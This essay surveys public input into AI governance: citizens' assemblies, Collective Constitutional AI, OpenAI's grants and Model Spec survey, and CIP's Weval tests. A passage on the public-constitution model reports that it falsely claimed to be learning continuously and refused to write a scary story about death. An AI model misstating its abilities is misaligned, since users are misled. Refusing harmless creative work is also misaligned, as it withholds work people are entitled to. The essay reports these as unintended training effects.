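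EPFL and the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz paid for the assembly. No government had commissioned it, so none had promised a response. EPFL said it planned to publicise the proposals and explore how they could contribute to future debates.

The assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, had a more direct route to a decision. The county government itself asked how it should use AI, after local radio reported that some governments in the state were already using it without clear policies. *Assembling in the Age of AI*, an event announcement by the think tank New America, says that 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends in 2026. They spent more than 1,000 hours in total, about 25 each, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations "with strong consensus". The narrower question helped, because a county can change how its own staff use AI without waiting for anyone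 else. But the county invited residents to help shape the answer, which doesn't commit it to adopting their recommendations. Two county officials were due to discuss the results publicly on 2 November.

Ireland could test a citizens' assembly on AI at the national level. Its parliamentary committee on AI recommended one on 9 June 2026, but the decision lies with the government. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the committee's vice chair, James Geoghegan, who argued that earlier Irish assemblies had "generated real momentum for action".

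### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Landemore and CIP's Audrey Tang want an assembly to consider how fast companies should develop the most powerful AI. They argued for this in September 2026, days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Landemore and Tang think agreement among executives is not enough, because each company fears its rivals and the American and Chinese governments fear each other.

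They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game based on a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Everyone prefers the stag, and a hunter goes after the hare only if he fears that someone else will.

To illustrate this comparison with made-up numbers, suppose that slowing down together is worth 4 to each side, racing is worth 3 whatever the other side does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If a side thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, its expected payoff from slowing down is 4p, so it should slow down only if p is above three-quarters. Trustworthy information about the rival can solve the problem by raising p above that level. But if racing ahead of a rival that has slowed down is worth 5, racing is the better choice no matter what the rival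 does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance alone will not help.

The companies fit the stag hunt fairly well. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies describe "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. The companies' leaders had endorsed the idea by September, but Stokel-Walker notes in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026) that they had offered little help with the details.

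The US government is a harder case. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump's remark that September that "whoever wins AI, wins". *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that Trump threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow down. The government therefore seems to value the lead itself, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Landemore and Tang could answer that such talk comes from distrust of China and would fade if China visibly held back. Their argument depends on which explanation is right, and public statements cannot settle that.

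Amodei and Altman promised outside evaluators access to their systems similar to an employee's. Landemore and Tang welcome this but point out that the labs themselves would hire the evaluators and define the risk thresholds. A rival company has little reason to trust the evaluators' reports, and a rival government has even less. To give all sides reassurance they can believe, Landemore and Tang propose an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and answers to neither the labs nor any national government.

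But ordinary people cannot inspect a model. The essay *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are good at setting values and acceptable levels of risk, and at judging afterwards whether institutions behaved legitimately. They are too slow for emergencies and lack the expertise to diagnose technical failures, and giving them the necessary details could be dangerous. This suggests a narrower role, in which an assembly sets the thresholds and independent evaluators report whether the labs have met them. That would address Landemore and Tang's complaint about the labs' own thresholds, but governments would still have to trust the evaluators.

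It is also unclear why governments would listen. Hendrix collects five American polls from 2026 in which 55% to 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, and the administration still rejected a slowdown. An assembly could give much more detail than a poll about what a slower pace should involve, and could show whether people elsewhere agree. But if its main message is that the public wants more caution, American officials have already heard it. Chinese members would also need to be able to speak freely, or those officials would dismiss their views as the Chinese government's.

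The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* objects to the deliberative model of politics, arguing that its enthusiasts idealise citizens' capacity to reason and replace "the jostle of politics" with calm argument. An assembly normally disbands once it has made its recommendations, whereas parties, unions and movements can keep pressing a demand after a government has refused it.

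A month before her essay with Tang, Landemore conceded in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that there may not be enough time for a full global assembly. She proposed starting with a consultation through chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which could produce a draft statement of principles within months. People from many countries would then revise the draft in online discussions, and national assemblies and a final global one could follow if time allowed. She compared the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments damage their reputations by ignoring.

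That plan is more practical, but it begins on the AI companies' own platforms, even though the September proposal calls for independence from those companies. Landemore acknowledges that AI models tend to compress the world's moral diversity and that a few labs would control them. Her safeguards are the later human stages and having the United Nations convene the final assembly. She fears that time might run out, in which case only the first stage, which depends most on the companies, would have happened.

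### AI stand-ins

Some researchers want to cut the cost of deliberation further by having AI take part on people's behalf. *Supercooperation*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's account of a workshop, describes Habermolt, a system by Joseph Low and Oscar Duys in Singapore that builds an agent from a user's views and sends it into online debates. Users can read what the agent argued and correct it, so they keep some control without attending.

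In an essay for the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels object to simulations that replace citizens' participation.

CIP's digital twin evaluation tests how faithfully models represent groups of people. CIP has also announced a framework that will use Global Dialogues results to check whether agents act in line with what individuals and groups want.

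To stand in for deliberation, a model would have to predict how discussion changes people's answers as well as match their survey responses. In Meta's 2023 forum, Spaniards moved 16 points towards human-like chatbots after considering the same proposal that moved Germans slightly away from them. A model could reproduce both countries' initial answers perfectly and still fail to predict these changes. Testing whether it can predict them would require surveys from before and after a real discussion, which Stanford's forums collect but a single round of Global Dialogues does not.

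## How public views reach AI models

Public views can reach a model in three ways. A developer can train the model on principles that members of the public chose, or it can revise the written rules for how the model should behave. Anyone with access to the model can also test it against the public's criteria. CIP has worked mainly on training and testing, and OpenAI mainly on written rules.

### Training on a public constitution

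CIP's 2023 project with Anthropic used Constitutional AI, a way of training a model with a written list of principles called a constitution. The model writes two answers to each prompt, and an AI system picks the one that better fits a principle. Training then steers the model towards the preferred kind of answer. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that outsiders can understand and debate such a list more easily than the crowdworker judgements used in the usual training method.

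*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team replaced Anthropic's list of rules for a chatbot with one from the public. They asked 1,002 American adults to help write the rules, using a version of Polis that required participants to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. They supplied 21 seed statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. The process collected 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes, about 38 per person.

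Moderators cut the statements to 275. They mostly removed statements that were repetitive, offensive or unintelligible, but also requests that this kind of training could not meet, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity. This meant participants could influence only the chatbot's responses, not the systems Anthropic built around it.

The team ranked the remaining statements by Polis's group-informed consensus score. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the highest-ranked public statements until they had the same number, which put the cut-off score at 0.723. Polis had found two opinion groups, so a statement could pass if about 85% of each group agreed with it (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72). The team then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".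 This produced 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's constitution.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* warns that this is a kind of majority rule. The threshold was much stricter than a simple majority, but it protected only minorities that Polis identified as a group. It also removed the most divisive questions. A statement putting the common good above individual rights failed to qualify, as did one putting individual liberty above collective welfare. Huang and colleagues see the high level of agreement as a hopeful sign that public input could cross party lines. But few people would vote against a friendly or honest chatbot. Disagreement is more likely when two popular principles conflict, and the team left those trade-offs to the model.

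The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. Anthropic's version had principles with no close match in the public's, such as not giving an impression of medical authority.

### What the public's model did differently

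The team trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They performed about equally well on tests of ability:

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU), correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people (Elo points) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people (Elo points) | 0 | 22 |

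Elo is a rating system from chess in which the gap between two scores predicts how often one side wins. A gap of 22 points means raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution in about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the models equivalent on harmlessness, although the 22-point gap was just large enough to be statistically significant.

The clearest benefit was on BBQ, a social bias test that measures whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. The public's model was less biased in all nine categories, with an especially large drop in bias for disability. The team suggests that the accessibility principle may explain that drop, but they could not confirm this because they did not train a third model without the principle.

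On political questions, the public's model gave answers two to three percentage points less representative of every group from very conservative to very liberal. The team thinks this was because the model more often declined to give an opinion. Participants had asked for impartiality, and an impartial chatbot will not answer a political survey the way a person does. Matching people's opinions can therefore conflict with following their instructions, and a developer has to decide which of these "reflecting the public" means.

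Some principles also had effects that the voters probably did not intend. One favoured the "least scary" response, and the public's model refused to write a scary story about death. Another, presumably meant to make the chatbot improve, favoured responses that indicate learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public's model claimed to be learning continuously and getting smarter, while the model with Anthropic's constitution correctly denied this. Huang and colleagues recommend that future projects show participants examples of a model's behaviour, which might have revealed such problems before the vote.

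These examples are informal, and the team had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, noted that researchers had not yet investigated whether such models follow specific principles.

Anthropic did not adopt the public's constitution as a whole. Its Claude 3 model card from March 2024 reports one addition to Claude's constitution from this project, a principle encouraging respect for disability rights. When Anthropic published a new, much longer constitution in January 2026, it described taking feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models rather than from a sample of the public.

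### OpenAI's grants

OpenAI began by paying other people to develop methods for gathering public input. Its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) explains that a committee of employees and outside experts chose the ten winning teams from applicants in 113 countries. The teams sought different kinds of input from the public, as three of them illustrate.

The Collective Dialogues team wanted a policy that most people would support. Participants discussed an issue, AI drafted policy clauses, experts curated the drafts, and participants voted on the result. All the guidelines from its American sessions, including those on vaccine information, had over 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans. But a few people in every session thought it was wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and the majority outvoted them. Support across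 parties can therefore hide a minority that does not follow party lines. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) extended this approach by having the public set objectives and experts write the detailed rules to achieve them.

"Generative Social Choice" describes a way to produce a short list of statements that represents the whole range of opinion. If the list has five statements for 100 people, each statement should represent about 20 of them. A language model drafts statements for groups of like-minded people and predicts how strongly each person would agree. The method guarantees that no group of 20 would all strongly support a statement missing from the list while all being less satisfied with the ones that represent them. A sizeable minority therefore gets its own statement, whereas under Polis's consensus score it can veto everyone else's. The guarantee depends on accurate predictions from the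 model, and a developer given five conflicting statements still has to choose a rule for its AI to follow.

The Democratic Fine-Tuning team looked for the values behind people's opinions. A chatbot presented a scenario, asked participants how an AI should respond, and summarised what mattered to them on "value cards" that they could review. Participants then judged whether one value was wiser than another in that situation, and the team combined these judgements into a "moral graph". People who disagree about a policy may agree about which values are wiser. However, the chatbot chose the follow-up questions and wrote the cards, so it could influence the values it recorded.

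OpenAI drew several lessons from the grants:

- Views often changed, sometimes from one day to the next, so a developer may need to ask repeatedly.
- Some teams found that people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of how models behaved.
- Most teams struggled to reach people with poor internet access. A team from the Philippine news organisation Rappler also found that speech recognition worked badly in major Filipino languages.
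- Some participants were nervous about AI helping to write policy and wanted to know when and how organisers used it.

Many teams also found that participants became more hopeful that the public could guide AI. This does not show that the participants' guidance was good or that anyone followed it. OpenAI responded by forming a Collective Alignment team to collect public input and build it into its models.

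### Rewriting the Model Spec

The new team's main published result concerns the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English and a third of whom lived in the United States.

Each participant saw five to 20 prompts on subjects where the best answer is a matter of judgement, with four possible responses to each. Without reading the Spec, participants ranked the responses, explained their choices and rated criteria for a good answer. OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, read the Spec and rank the same responses. On average, participants agreed with its ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

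The 80% figure measures agreement between participants and GPT-5 Thinking's interpretation of the Spec, not the share of people who approve of the Spec. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of responses, a random ranking would have scored 50%. The Spec leaves much open, so the figure also depends on how the model interpreted it. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced the model, which could have made it agree with participants for reasons unrelated to the Spec.

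OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, proposed new wording and kept the changes that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as how participants would want a model to handle an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But a researcher could not read every response to a much larger survey.

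Internal reviewers then decided which changes to accept. OpenAI adopted some, including clearer wording and changes of principle. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the adopted changes affected the guidance on political content. OpenAI declined or postponed others, notably on tailored political content and erotica. The reviewers worried about risks that participants had not been asked to consider, such as political persuasion targeted at individuals on a mass scale. Participants had also judged erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance on chatbots.

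These are sensible worries, but OpenAI could have put them to the participants. In a Deliberative Poll, participants would have read about them in the briefing material and then given a second judgement. OpenAI instead collected quick preferences and later discounted some because they had been formed too quickly. It also did not check the final proposals with participants, and it admits that its interpretation may not match what they meant.

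OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that public feedback has led to many changes since 2024. It counts feedback forms, public criticism and "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs" as public feedback, so it is unclear how much the survey contributed. Any employee can propose a change, and a group of staff from across the company approves the final version. OpenAI also says that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so a revision prompted by the public might not affect how ChatGPT behaves.

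OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to exercise good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company said it writes the Spec and sets the limits within which developers and users can direct its models.

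It is unclear whether public input shaped this revision, since OpenAI's stated reason for it concerns what its models can do. The 2025 survey may still have an indirect influence through text that OpenAI kept. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

### Turning criteria into tests

Anyone with access to a model can test it, even without the developer's cooperation, which is needed to train the model or rewrite its rules. CIP built Weval to run such tests. A user writes a "blueprint", a file with prompts and criteria for what a good answer should contain or avoid. Weval sends the prompts to several models, and other language models judge how well each answer meets each criterion. Weval then combines these judgements into scores.

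CIP used this approach to test models for political bias in the United States, drawing on input from about 1,000 people. The evaluation had 400 prompts and 107 criteria. Breaking "bias" into criteria lets people debate what the word means and see where a model fails. Suppose one model presents both sides fairly in 90% of its answers but avoids loaded language in only 50%, while another manages 70% on each. Both average 70%, but the first model's developer mainly needs to reduce loaded language, while the second's needs to improve on both criteria.

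An average also treats the criteria as equally important unless someone weights them. OpenAI later analysed the criteria from its 2025 survey, which participants had rated from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), so its data show how much people cared about them. But nobody else saw the criteria that participants wrote themselves, so each of those has only its author's rating. A vote in Polis would show how widely people share a criterion but not how much it matters to them, and a good test would need to measure both.

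Using a language model as the judge raises the same problem as OpenAI's use of GPT-5 Thinking. A judge with a political slant may rate answers with the same slant as neutral. For a test of political bias, CIP would need to compare the judge's scores with those of people from different parties.

OpenAI has its own test suite, Model Spec Evals, which checks its models against rules that OpenAI wrote. Weval's main advantage is that it can test models against criteria that no developer has accepted. But developers can ignore the results, so CIP can claim influence only if a developer changes something in response.

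### Evidence of influence

The best evidence of CIP's influence on a lab comes from Anthropic. Huang and colleagues suggest that their study may be one of the first cases in which the public collectively directed a language model's behaviour. That fairly describes their research model, and Anthropic's model card documents the single principle from the study that was used in Claude. The evidence from OpenAI is weaker. Its reply to CIP's 2023 risk survey mostly described work it was already doing, and OpenAI ran the 2025 survey itself.

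CIP's influence on governments is harder to establish. Taiwan's 2024 assembly on information integrity is evidence of a close partnership with CIP, given Tang's ties to both, but it does not show that Taiwan adopted a policy because of CIP. Taiwan had used Polis for years before CIP existed.

### Who keeps the decision

*Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. It covers each project's purpose, design and results, and compares the projects with the broader aims of deliberative democracy. These matter because a company that commissions a consultation can limit both what people are asked and what is done with their answers. OpenAI chose the prompts for its survey and the responses that people could rank, and its staff then decided which preferences to act on. Anthropic asked participants how a chatbot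 should behave, but not whether the company should release it.

*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* argues that the public also needs to be able to contest a company's decisions. People disagree about what fairness or the public interest requires, so it matters who settles those disagreements and how they account for the result. A survey gives people a say before the decision but no way to appeal if the company misreads or disregards their answers.

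The companies reply that they are not trying to replace the law. Democracy Technologies' *Open AI’s grant for deliberative processes* notes that OpenAI called its grants "complements rather than substitutes" for government regulation, and that Meta described its forum on bullying in similar terms. This answers critics who fear that companies want to regulate themselves, but not those who complain about who decides, since a company can support regulation and still ignore its own consultation.

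CIP argues that generative AI will shape how people work and communicate, so the public needs a say in how models behave even while companies control them. In *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, it calls this input "crucial". The argument is persuasive as long as consultation does not replace stronger forms of public control. Huang and colleagues warn that their method could distract from public input into decisions about how companies are run, or mislead people into thinking that it suits those decisions too.

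The field is small, and many of the people best qualified to assess a company's consultation have helped with one. In its report on the grants, OpenAI thanked Megill, who co-developed Polis; Ovadya, the lead author of the Democracy Levels; and Landemore, who now wants an assembly independent of the labs. Their involvement probably made the grants better, and it does not discredit their criticism.

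OpenAI published the data from its 2025 survey, so other researchers can look for preferences the company overlooked and test whether a different model would have interpreted the Spec differently. They can publish any mistakes they find, but OpenAI has no obligation to reconsider its decision.
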